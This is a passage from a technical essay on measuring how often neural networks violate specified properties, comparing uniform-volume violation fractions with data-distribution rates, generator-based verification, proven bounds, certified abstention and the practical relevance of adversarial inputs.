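Salvatore and colleagues answer some of these doubts in their appendices. To check whether distances from static are relevant to photographs, they repeated the search for the truck class, starting from photographs of other classes. Across the networks, distances from photographs correlated strongly with distances from static and were slightly shorter. This is the most direct evidence that behaviour far from the data manifold can predict vulnerability near it. But it supports ranking networks by distance, which is a different quantity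 from the violation fraction.

They also varied the number of samples. For CIFAR-10, the participation ratio levelled off as the number approached a million. The TwoNN estimate kept rising with the logarithm of the sample size, but the order of the networks stayed the same, so a shortage of samples does not explain the ranking. These checks do not settle how the noisy starting points affect the estimated dimensions, because the appendix that starts from photographs reports distances but not dimensions.

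An earlier study with two of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), starts from training photographs instead of noise. It takes a photograph of one class and searches for an image of another class, changing the photograph only along a few random directions. The researchers increase the number of directions until the search reliably reaches 50% confidence, then subtract that number from 3,072 to get the dimension of the target region. For a CIFAR-10 network with over 90% accuracy, every class's region had more than 3,000 dimensions, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough.

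This makes it unlikely that the high dimension comes only from noisy starting points. But the method measures how wide a region looks from the photograph, not how close it is. A random line through a photograph almost always crosses a flat boundary somewhere, so the region beyond it counts as almost full-dimensional whether it begins at a distance of 0.1 or 100 from the photograph.

The earlier study also found the opposite relationship with robustness. Networks with higher-dimensional regions lost less accuracy under Gaussian noise and other corruptions, and larger training sets raised the dimension. The two studies measure dimension differently and test different kinds of robustness. But Ford and colleagues found that training against attacks also reduces errors on noise, so the difference in the kind of robustness tested does not easily explain the reversal. Dimension is a weak candidate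 for the cause of adversarial examples because its correlation with robustness changes sign between the two methods.

### Larger images

If high-dimensional geometry makes networks vulnerable, attacks should become easier as the number of pixels grows. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* tests this on photographs of seeds (VegSeed) and food (Food-30), and on synthetic pictures that networks must trace to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB). The study reduced the same pictures to sizes between 64 and 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks, using four designs, each trained ordinarily and with each of three defences. For each network, it measured the mean squared change per value that was enough to mislead the network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

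For the most robust network at each size, this change fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 between the smallest and largest pictures. The Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the product of the mean squared change and the number of values, rose in all three collections.

| Collection | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | Length, 64 pixels | Length, 400 pixels |
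| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VegSeed | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.000071 | 0.0000031 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Attacks on large pictures are thus harder to see but not shorter, although some ordinary networks also became vulnerable to shorter changes. For a ResNet-50 on ResynthDB, the length fell from 0.29 to 0.16, perhaps because image generators leave very faint traces.

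The study does not attribute the trend to geometry alone. Theorems that prove adversarial examples inevitable assume that the data spread widely through the input box, but the study found that they occupy very little of it. A box fitted around the images of an average seed class, aligned with their principal directions, had a volume of about $10^{-1067}$ at 32 pixels a side and $10^{-34{,}900}$ at 96. These estimates rely on many altered copies of each image because the original collections are too small, but the volumes are far below what the theorems require. Whether the trend comes from geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of neural networks remains open.

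Near a flat boundary, the chance that uniform noise of a fixed size per pixel causes an error depends only on the Euclidean distance to the boundary. In all three collections, this distance grew with the size of the picture. The formula therefore predicts a smaller violation fraction in the local boxes of larger pictures, even though an attacker needs to change each pixel less.

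## Counting violations under the data distribution instead

The data violation rate avoids the uniform measure by weighting each input by how often it occurs in use. Nobody can write down the data distribution for images, so most methods put a generator in its place. If *g* turns latent numbers *z* with distribution *p* into images, these methods measure

$$\text{generated rate}=P_{z\sim p}\bigl[f(g(z))\ \text{violates the property}\bigr].$$

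The generated rate equals the data violation rate if generated images have the same distribution as real ones. In the unit-square example, where the data lie evenly along the diagonal, the generator *g*(*z*) = (*z*, *z*) with *z* uniform between 0 and 1 reproduces the data distribution. With this generator, the network with a violation fraction of 0.64 has a generated rate of 0, and the network whose violations fill about 1% of the square has a generated rate of 0.5, the same as their data violation rates.

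A generator is usually a neural network too, so one can attach it to the front of *f* and treat the pair as a single network whose inputs are the latent numbers. If the latents are uniform between 0 and 1, the generated rate is the violation fraction of this joined network over its latent box. The uniform measure is not a problem there, because the generator was trained to imitate the data from uniform latents.

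### Weighted counting

Counting methods can also weight the inputs directly. NPAQ counts every input once, whereas weighted model counting adds up a weight for each violating input. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani extend this to continuous inputs in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024). The method splits the input space into flat-sided pieces on which a ReLU network is linear, lists the pieces $V_i$ on which the network violates the property and integrates a weight function *w* over each:

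$$\text{violation rate}=\frac{\sum_i\int_{V_i}w(x)\,dx}{\int_{B}w(x)\,dx}.$$

Suppose a network violates its property wherever $x_1+x_2>1$, which is half of the unit square. If the density of inputs is proportional to $x_2$, then $w=x_2$. The violating triangle has weight 1/3 and the whole square has weight 1/2, so the violation rate is 2/3.

The weights can come from a model learned from data. Morettin and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of eight units to predict whether a simulated person earns more than $35,000 a year, based on hourly wage, weekly hours and years of experience. It reached 90% accuracy. Their weights came from a density estimation tree, which divides the space of possible people into boxes and gives each box a probability. In one version of the data, women had lower hourly wages. As the network became more accurate on that version, the gap between how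 often it predicted a high income for men and for women widened sharply, although sex was not an input. These rates were exact for the learned population.

Morettin and colleagues also tested whether a higher wage, longer hours or more experience always raises the network's score. They switched to uniform weights for this test because the rule should hold for any person, however unusual. For one of the three inputs, a network trained on the unbiased data broke the rule in 20% of the volume. The uniform measure is thus reasonable for some properties, even when a population model is available.

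Exact integration does not scale to image networks. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of ReLU units, and integrating over one piece is at least as hard as computing its volume. The weight function also has to be simple enough to integrate, for example a polynomial on each piece, which rules out most image generators.

### Sampling

Sampling requires neither a formula for the distribution nor access to the network's weights. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Baluta, Chua and colleagues present PROVERO, which works with any distribution that the user can sample independently. It tests whether the violation probability is at most a threshold θ, given a tolerance η and an allowed failure probability δ, all chosen by the user. If the violation probability is at most θ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If it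 is above θ + η, PROVERO returns "no" with probability at least 1 − δ. Between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

A simpler method would take a fixed number of samples, estimate the probability and compare it with the threshold. The standard bound requires

$$N>\frac{12\ln(1/\delta)}{\eta^2}$$

samples. For η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this is more than 55 million. At 70.9 milliseconds per image, the test would take over 1,083 hours on one graphics processor. PROVERO reduces the number of samples by varying the precision of its internal tests, and it handled large image networks within an hour. Neither the number of pixels nor the size of the network appears in the formula, although a larger network takes longer to run on each sample.

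PROVERO measures robustness by sampling uniformly around individual images and looking for the largest radius at which errors remain sufficiently rare. This radius correlated strongly with the smallest change that known attacks needed to cause an error, as one would expect if decision boundaries are roughly flat. The radius does not measure the violation rate under the data distribution, because nearly all the sampled images lie off the data manifold. PROVERO's guarantee is equally valid for samples of noise and of photographs, so the user has to choose the relevant distribution.

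Estimating a data violation rate does not always require a generator. Photographs collected independently under the conditions of use are samples from the data distribution, so the test error on them estimates the data violation rate for the property "the network gives the correct class".

The main limit is the number of samples. If the violation rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent draws contain no violation is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

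$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a network makes no errors on 10,000 test images, its violation rate could still be 0.03%, which would be 300 errors a day for a service that classifies a million images a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion takes about three billion images without an error. A failure that affects one image in a million has only a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 images.

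These limits assume that inputs in use follow the same distribution as the test inputs. If some inputs are up to *c* times as common in use as in testing, the violation rate can be up to *c* times as high. Suppose fog appears in 1% of test images and causes all the violations, and the overall violation rate is 0.1%. At a site with fog in 20% of images, the rate would be 2%, even though the network fails on the same share of foggy images.

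### Proven bounds on the rate

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) proves bounds on the violation rate instead of estimating it from samples. Like the exact counter of Marzari and colleagues, the algorithm repeatedly splits the input space into boxes, but it adds up their probabilities instead of their volumes. The total probability of the boxes proven to violate the property is a lower bound on the violation rate, and 1 minus the total probability of the boxes proven to satisfy it is an upper bound. Both bounds are valid whenever the user stops the algorithm, which uses the input distribution only to compute the probability of each box.

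One of their tests used three ACAS Xu networks with uniform inputs. The table gives their bounds on the violation rate after three running times, along with exact values from an older tool, ProVe_SLR.

| Network | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N4,9 | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
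| N5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

For a realistic distribution, Boetius and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network, a model of how variables depend on one another, to US census data. They then checked whether a network with ten hidden units predicts high incomes at similar rates for men and women. The algorithm needed less than 30 minutes for up to seven input variables. With eight variables, which allow 2.4 billion combinations, it did not finish within an hour. With four variables, networks of up to 10,000 units took hardly longer than small ones, so the number of inputs seems to be the main obstacle. (The larger networks were no more accurate, so their decision boundaries may have been just as simple.)

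The method also handles correlated normal inputs by adding a linear map in front of the network to turn independent numbers into correlated ones. An image generator could replace the linear map, but it would usually have far more than eight latents. Splitting the range of each of 32 latents once produces $2^{32}$ boxes, or about 4.3 billion.

### Following a line through latent space

One way around this is to study only a line through the latent space. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) does this with a method called ApproxLine, later known as GenProve. The method encodes two pictures, such as a face turned to the left and its mirror image, and draws a straight line between their latent codes. The generator turns this line into a curved path of images in which the head gradually turns. ApproxLine computes the share of the path on which an attribute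 detector still finds a given attribute, such as "bald".

Standard verifiers do badly on this task because they enclose the images in a convex set, which also contains the average of the two end pictures, an image of two half-transparent faces. ApproxLine instead follows the path through each layer as a chain of straight segments, each with its share of the probability. A ReLU unit bends a segment where the unit's input changes sign, which splits the segment, so the chain can grow with every layer. To keep the number of segments manageable, ApproxLine encloses groups of short neighbouring segments in boxes and adds up their probabilities. At the end, it can then split the remaining segments exactly into parts with and without the attribute. A box counts towards the lower bound only if all of it has the attribute, and towards the upper bound if any of it does.

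Mirman and colleagues joined a generator with 74,128 neurons to a detector with 24,676 and tested 100 pairs of celebrity portraits with matching attributes. The bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average and took under 30 seconds to compute. Random sampling often failed to reach that precision within the one-minute limit. In another test, they added a moustache to a face by moving its latent code. The detector provably kept its answer on 30 of 40 attributes along the whole path. For the attribute "no beard", the detector was correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path.

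These bounds are very tight, but a line covers only one direction of a latent space with 32 or 64 dimensions. The calculation also treats all points between the two codes as equally likely, although there is no reason to expect real faces to be spread evenly along that line. The result is a proven rate for one gradual change to one face, not a data violation rate.

### Verifying a camera-based controller

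Another solution is to use a generator with few inputs. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for a network that uses images from a wing-mounted camera to steer an aircraft along a runway. The images have only 8 by 16 grey pixels. The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latents for other variation, such as where the painted dashes appear.

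Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Because most verifiers require simple ReLU layers, the researchers trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate the generator and joined it to the controller. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the largest and smallest steering angles that any generated image could cause, and the researchers used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next.

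This calculation proves that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The guarantee covers every image the generator can produce from the permitted latents, so it does not depend on how often each image occurs. Even if a controller fails on only one generated image in a million, it passes only if the resulting steering still keeps the aircraft in the safe region.

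The guarantee depends on which latents are permitted. The generator often produced images with visible flaws when a latent was close to −1 or 1, so Katz and colleagues restricted both latents to the range from −0.8 to 0.8, which removes 36% of the latent square. The restriction is a reasonable way to exclude unnatural images when the goal is a guarantee over all generated images. But a violation rate computed with the same restriction would leave out more than a third of the generator's probability.

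Katz and colleagues also checked whether the generator had missed any of its training images. For each one, a verifier searched for the closest image the generator could produce for the same position and heading. One version of the generator did badly because it produced only the gaps between the painted dashes, a failure known as mode collapse. They used a better version, but even a perfect score would show only that the generator covers the views in its simulated training images. They leave other weather and times of day to future work.

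*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still describes this approach as the state of the art for controllers that use images. In 2021, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues proposed a more general version called distribution-based falsification and verification (DFV). According to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), DFV was the first method to use a model of the environment to direct both verifiers and searches for counterexamples towards meaningful inputs.

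*VeriFlow* (2024) applies the idea to handwritten digits of 10 by 10 pixels. It connects a flow, which is an invertible generator, to the classifier and passes the combined network to existing verifiers. The flow has as many latents as pixels, so it doesn't reduce the number of inputs, but it lets the user restrict verification to a chosen part of the distribution. The user can check the classifier on likely digits, or check that it is not overconfident on very unlikely ones.

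Many image generators end in smooth functions such as the sigmoid or tanh, but earlier methods for verifying joined networks assumed that both parts were piecewise linear. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) extends verification to these generators and reports a large gain in precision over existing approaches. Katz and colleagues imitated the generator with a ReLU network, which is no longer necessary, but the verified result still applies only to generated images.

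### What happens if the generator is slightly wrong

A generated rate supports a claim about real images only if the two distributions are close. The natural measure of closeness for this purpose is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of images. The violating images form such a set, so

$$\bigl|\text{data violation rate}-\text{generated rate}\bigr|\le \mathrm{TV}(\text{data},\text{generator}).$$

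Thin sets make this bound useless. Suppose real data lie on the diagonal $x_1=x_2$ of the unit square and the generator produces points on the line $x_1=x_2+0.001$. The difference is about a quarter of one brightness level, so no viewer could see it. But the two lines never meet, so the diagonal has probability 1 under the data and 0 under the generator, and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. A network that violates its property only where $|x_1-x_2|<0.0005$ would have a violation rate of 1 on the data and 0 on the generated points.

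Two curved manifolds could cross, but the total variation distance is still 1 if the crossing has probability 0 under both distributions. A flow spreads some density over the whole box, but its distance from the real distribution is also 1 if real images lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold. Such a manifold has no volume, so any model with an ordinary density gives it zero probability.

Camera noise gives real images some thickness, which softens this result. Suppose we can pair real images with generated ones so that both distributions are matched and the average distance within a pair is *W*. The smallest possible *W* is the Wasserstein distance. If the same Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is present in both kinds of image, then

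$$\mathrm{TV}\le\frac{W}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

For noise of one brightness level, σ is 1/255, and *W* must be below about 0.0001 to guarantee an error of at most 1%. Across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that allows a typical difference of less than a thousandth of a brightness level per value.

Smoothness of the network offers another way to a useful bound. Suppose the margin, which is negative where the network violates the property, is *L*-Lipschitz. If a real image violates the property, its generated partner either has a margin below some chosen number *t* or is at least *t*/*L* away. Markov's inequality limits the share of pairs that are so far apart, which gives

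$$\text{data violation rate}\le P\bigl(\text{generated margin}<t\bigr)+\frac{LW}{t}.$$

With *L* = 1, *W* = 0.1 and *t* = 2, the second term is 5%. A better generator or a flatter network would reduce it.

Current networks are often too steep for this bound to be useful. The reconstructions from Shamir and colleagues' autoencoder were on average 7.88 away from the original CIFAR-10 photographs, while a typical adversarial example was 0.305 away. A network whose margin falls to zero within 0.305 has a slope of at least that margin divided by 0.305. If we use 7.88 as a rough value for *W*, the second term drops below 1 only when *t* is more than about 26 times the typical margin. Nearly all generated images would then have a margin below *t*, so the first term would be close to 1. Better generators come closer to real photographs, but they would have to get within the distance at which the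 network starts to err.

If generated images lie slightly off the data manifold, they differ from real ones in directions normal to it, where training leaves the network's slopes undetermined and ordinary networks can be steep. A violation rate measured on generated images can therefore still reflect behaviour off the manifold, which it was meant to avoid. The error need not usually be large, since generated images are rarely displaced in exactly the direction an attacker would choose, and a network may respond to real and generated images in much the same way. In the runway experiment, the controller's estimates had similar errors on both. This comparison is evidence only about the images tested, so a guarantee about other images requires the formulas.

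Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show that training a generator on an autoencoder's compressed images can be understood as approximately minimising the Wasserstein distance between the generator's distribution and the data distribution. Latent diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, are trained this way. This is a good reason to use them here, but we still don't know how small the distance is after training. Estimating it from samples is limited by having too few images, as is estimating intrinsic dimension.

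### Rare cases and flawed images

A generator can miss whole kinds of image. If a kind of scene occurs once in 50,000 images, a training set of 50,000 has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A generator trained without an example has little basis for producing the scene with the right frequency. Drawing a billion images from the generator brings the sampling error close to zero but adds no information about real scenes absent from the training data. If the missing scenes have a total probability of *q*, they can contribute as much as *q* to the data violation rate.

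For failures common enough to appear in a test set, real images give a direct estimate of how often they occur and a way to check a generator. For much rarer failures, there are too few real images to check whether the generator produces the relevant scenes often enough. A physical simulator may handle these rare failures better than a learned generator because its designers can include events that no camera has recorded, though they still have to decide how likely those events are.

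A generator may also cause the opposite problem by producing images that no camera would take. If 2% of its images are badly smeared and the network fails on all of them, they add two percentage points to the violation rate on generated images. A latent-space attack can exaggerate the importance of such flaws by searching for them, whereas a rate weights them by how often the generator produces them. But when failures on realistic images are much rarer than 2%, the flawed images can still account for almost all of the measured rate. Removing them requires a rule for what counts as natural, and a strict rule may also remove unusual but realistic scenes.

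### Rare outputs of language models

The choice of distribution is just as important for text. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton estimate how often small language models choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word) on inputs from a formally specified distribution, when that choice is too rare for ordinary sampling to find. Importance sampling searches for inputs that cause the output and corrects for having drawn them too often. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal scores and extends it to rare values. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods did better than plain sampling. The estimates still depend on the input distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish, so a uniform draw would almost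 always be noise. Another language model could write more natural inputs, but the estimated rate would then apply to that model's text, which may omit the unusual requests that cause the rare output.

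## Whether failures on unnatural inputs matter for safety

A measure based on the data distribution gives unnatural inputs almost no weight. That does no harm if a network's behaviour on them has no consequences, which is the last claim of the original objection. Disputes over this claim are usually about whether an unnatural input has a correct answer, whether such inputs can reach the system, or whether a filter can stop them.

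### Is there a right answer off the manifold?

A network can fail on an input only if someone has specified what it should do there. The most permissive specification requires nothing off the manifold. For example, an animal classifier is meant for photographs of animals, and no animal is a better label for static than any other. Stutz and colleagues' definition of an on-manifold adversarial example fits this view, because an image with zero probability has no true class. If only natural images can violate a property, the violation fraction of the whole box is practically zero for every network. However, a photograph of a stop sign with faint artificial grain is also off the manifold, so this specification would allow the label "speed limit", which few people would accept.

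A stricter specification, such as local robustness, gives a photograph's label to every altered version close to it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this label propagation in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They point out that it covers only a small fraction of the input space and that the rest is hard to evaluate automatically. It also measures closeness badly, because the measured distance can be as large for a barely visible sideways shift as for a change that ruins the picture.

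The inherited label can be wrong even very near the original image. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, examined the counterexamples that αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier, found around handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's answer. In one case, the verifier reported a violation because the network read a 0 as a 6, but the picture looked like both.

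An expert could not inspect thousands of images, so other networks voted on the labels. Nine networks classified each digit and thirteen classified each photograph, and a label counted as acceptable if about 30% of them chose it. For one digit network with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, the vote marked 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%) as false positives. For one CIFAR-10 network, it marked 12 of 615 (2.0%). The counts over all tested networks and settings give false-positive rates of 5.7% for digits and 3.4% for photographs.

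The vote misjudged 57 of the 695 digit images that Afzal and colleagues checked by hand: 13 of the 48 supposed false positives were real errors, and 44 of the 647 supposed errors were false positives. That makes 79 false positives in total, or 11.4%. (The paper gives 12.86%, which does not fit these counts or its own figure of 88.63% for real errors.) They then reran the verifier, allowing any label that the vote had allowed for the original digit. By their manual check, the false-positive rate fell to 3.2%, and the number of digits the verifier could prove safe rose from 294 to 307 out of 993.

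Most counterexamples were therefore real errors, and the choice of label is a modest problem on average, but it can badly distort the violation fraction of a single image. Suppose an image labelled 4 could equally well be a 9, and the network's decision boundary runs through the middle of the local box around it. The violation fraction would be about 50%, although every answer the network gives in the box is defensible.

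### Abstention

The remaining specification asks the network to abstain, which for a classifier means giving every class about the same low confidence. Abstention gives the uniform volume a clear meaning. Almost the whole box is static, and the correct response to static is to recognise nothing. With *M* classes and a tolerance of 10%, the violation fraction is

$$P_{x\ \text{uniform}}\Bigl[\max_y p(y\mid x)>\frac{1.1}{M}\Bigr],$$

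the share of all possible images in which the network claims to recognise something. Nobody has to label any of these images. Natural images, on which the network should be confident, fill too little of the box to affect the result.

The specification needs a transition zone, because a photograph with faint grain should still get its usual label. Uniform samples almost never fall in that zone. For CIFAR-10-sized images, a typical sample is at a Euclidean distance of at least 16 from any given image, while a local box that lets each input value change by up to 8/255 extends at most 1.74 from its centre.

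Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, built classifiers that abstain with a mathematical guarantee. Their method combines the network's answer with an even spread over the classes:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+\frac1M\,\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is an estimated density of the images the network should classify, $p_{\text{out}}$ is an estimated density of everything else, and λ, which they set to 1, represents how common the second group is. The network's answer is almost unchanged where $p_{\text{in}}$ is much larger, but its confidence falls towards 1/*M* where $p_{\text{out}}$ is much larger. With ten classes, the confidence is at most 11% once $p_{\text{out}}$ is at least 89 times $p_{\text{in}}$.

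Both densities are mixtures of 100 Gaussian components, and the method makes every component of $p_{\text{out}}$ at least twice as wide as any component of $p_{\text{in}}$. A narrow Gaussian is higher near its centre but falls off faster, so the wide components have the higher density far from the data. If a narrow component has standard deviation σ and a wide one with the same centre has 2σ, then in 3,072 dimensions typical points of the narrow one lie about 55σ from the centre and typical points of the wide one about 111σ. The two densities are equal at 75.4σ, and less than 0.1σ further out the wide one is already 89 times the narrow one.

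The guarantee also covers whole regions. To bound the confidence on all images within a radius *R* of a given image, Meinke and Hein treat that image as if it were *R* closer to every centre of $p_{\text{in}}$ and *R* further from every centre of $p_{\text{out}}$. If the bound is low even then, the confidence is low throughout the region. They drew 200 uniform noise images, found the largest region around each in which their method provably stays within 10% of an even spread across the classes, and searched the same regions for images that make other methods confident.

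The table shows results for CIFAR-10. Separation is the probability that a random photograph gets a higher confidence than a random noise image, so 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. Outlier exposure trains a network to spread its confidence evenly across the classes on a large collection of unrelated images. ACET, the method of Hein and colleagues, searches near each of those images for the one that gets the highest confidence, and trains the network to spread its confidence evenly on that image instead.

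| Method | Test error | Separation from raw noise | Separation after the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 5.6% | 96.8% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 4.7% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 6.1% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Meinke and Hein | 5.8% | 100% | 100% |

On raw noise, even the ordinary network was usually less confident than on photographs. After the search, it was more confident on the noise images than on almost any photograph. Uniform sampling would therefore have missed a failure in the neighbourhood of each of the 200 draws. Meinke and Hein measure distance in a way that lets an image move further in directions in which photographs vary a lot, so these neighbourhoods are not ordinary balls, but they checked that the neighbourhoods contained no training or test images.

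Abstaining on noise is also easier than abstaining on unfamiliar photographs. The guaranteed method separated CIFAR-10 from uniform noise perfectly, but separated it from CIFAR-100, which shows other kinds of objects, only 94.2% of the time. A camera is far more likely to capture an unfamiliar object than uniform noise. On CIFAR-100, the method also had a higher test error than the ordinary network, 25.9% compared with 23.3%.

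### Stable answers to meaningless inputs

Robustness is misleading when a network should abstain. A robustness certificate proves that the predicted class stays the same throughout a local box, whether or not that class is correct. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues asked whether such certificates could help a system check its own predictions during use, when nobody knows the true class.

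Certificates could help filter out errors on familiar images. For networks that classify traffic signs, accepting only answers certified to stay the same throughout a small box around the image removed about 75% of the misclassified images and about 11% of the correctly classified ones. Misclassified images tend to lie close to a decision boundary, where a small change can alter the answer.

Certificates are easy to obtain far from the training data. As an input is scaled up, the lead of the winning class keeps growing, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem on confidence, while a change of fixed size alters that lead by no more than before. Franco and colleagues prove that almost every input receives a certificate once it is scaled up enough. They also note that this is unlikely for images, whose values stay between 0 and 1.

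Franco and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network with outlier exposure and used the size of the largest certified box around each picture to distinguish traffic signs from other pictures. This method scored 18.9% on CIFAR-10 photographs and 34.2% on house numbers, both worse than guessing, because the irrelevant pictures tended to have the larger boxes. The network's ordinary confidence scored 97.9% and 97.7%. In the other three versions of the network, box size did better than guessing but usually worse than the best standard detector. They recommend combining certificates with a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

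VGG16 classified nearly all static as "doormat", so it would do very well on a property that requires a stable class and badly on one that forbids recognising any object in static. The fraction of the whole box that violates a property is therefore meaningful only if there is a reason to require that property.

### Who can send an unnatural input?

A specification matters in practice only if some input can break it. Gilmer and colleagues examined more than fifty papers on defences against adversarial examples, nearly all of which assume an attacker who receives a random photograph and may change it only slightly. They then looked for real attackers and sorted them by which inputs each is free to submit.

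| What the attacker may submit | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A given input with changes nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Any input that looks real to a person | A disguised face at a guarded entrance |
| Any input that carries a certain content | Spam, or a working piece of malware |
| Anything at all | A stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition |

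"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no convincing case in which an attacker needs the change to be undetectable. Viewers of a pirated match do not mind a cropped picture or a large border. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. This is the best argument for ignoring errors in small local boxes, but it does not support ignoring unnatural inputs in general, because real attackers usually have more freedom than papers on adversarial examples assume.

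Some attackers can use inputs that resemble noise. Gilmer and colleagues cite recordings that people cannot understand but that voice assistants interpret as commands. If nobody is in the room to become suspicious, the attacker has no reason to make the sound natural. A thief with a stolen phone can likewise hold anything in front of its sensors.

Other inputs keep their content but lie far outside any small box. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was then the best defended against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only the background. Drawing a line across the image at a random position and angle also caused errors, and the median number of attempts before an error was six. If all digits were equally vulnerable, roughly 11% to 13% of random lines would cause an error. This kind of violation rate is useful because it is measured over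 a uniform distribution on a few meaningful numbers, the line's position and angle, whereas a local box would spread the weight over all 784 pixels.

Physical attacks are similar. Gilmer and colleagues discuss stop signs that other researchers had altered so that classifiers misread them, and note that the alterations were easy to see. Users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, posted pictures that fooled it, including one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, apparently without any special knowledge of machine learning. Such pictures are unusual, but they come from a camera, so they are on-manifold in the sense used here. A violation rate for typical photographs would give them almost no weight, and the uniform volume would give them even less.

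### An opponent in a game

Board games offer an example that doesn't involve images. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human. They won by getting KataGo to make serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same strategy beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

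Every position in these games was legal, so nobody could reject it as an invalid input. But ordinary play between strong opponents presumably rarely leads to such positions, or the weakness would have shown up earlier. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not predict its record against this one. The data violation rate has the same limitation, because it is calculated on the assumption that inputs follow a distribution that does not depend on the network.

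Gilmer and colleagues say the difference depends on who moves first. If attackers fix their method before the defender trains a network, their inputs have a definite distribution, and the defender can collect examples and train on them. If the attackers move second, they choose inputs that suit the finished network, so the distribution changes when the network does. Wang and colleagues report that the underlying weakness in the Go program KataGo persisted even in versions trained specifically to resist the attack.

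Uniform volume would not have helped. Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty or hold a black or white stone, which gives about $1.7\times10^{172}$ boards, and almost all of them look like a random scatter of stones. A violation fraction over these boards would therefore measure KataGo's play almost entirely on random scatters.

### Which inputs a volume describes

Unnatural inputs can also arise by chance. Gilmer and colleagues mention stop signs blown over by the wind and pedestrians wearing shirts printed with road signs. They also cite an experiment in which moving one object around the background of a picture sometimes made a detector miss other objects. Faulty equipment can also produce unnatural inputs, as when a dead camera delivers a black frame or a bad connection repeats rows of pixels or leaves out blocks.

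None of these events produces a uniform draw from the box. Their probability depends on the weather, the street and the hardware, so an engineer who wants to know how often they cause errors has to simulate or record them. A few numbers describe each kind of fault, such as the position and size of a missing block, and a violation fraction over those numbers can be informative, but the uniform volume of the whole pixel box is not a reasonable substitute.

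It does exactly describe one sort of attacker, who submits random static and has no information about the network. If a share *v* of the box produces the desired result, the probability of success within *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-v)^n .$$

Suppose a phone locks after five failed attempts. If the violation fraction *v* is 1%, five tries with random static would unlock it 4.9% of the time. If *v* is one in a million, they would unlock it about five times in a million. A small *v* offers little protection against an attacker who searches for a failure. In Meinke and Hein's experiment, searches found failures near noise images that ordinary networks handled well. A *v* of exactly zero would stop both attackers, but an ordinary verifier proves that without counting violations.

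The 2018 paper argues in its main text that a classifier with errors in a larger volume should be easier to attack, provided the volume is measured over the inputs the attacker can produce. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, objects in a separate section that the volume of errors is irrelevant in most cases. He considers it more important whether errors are easy to find, whether they recur reliably and whether different networks share them. His example is a simple attack that takes a single step along the gradient. The set of images it can produce has no volume, yet for most undefended networks it contains an error with very high probability.

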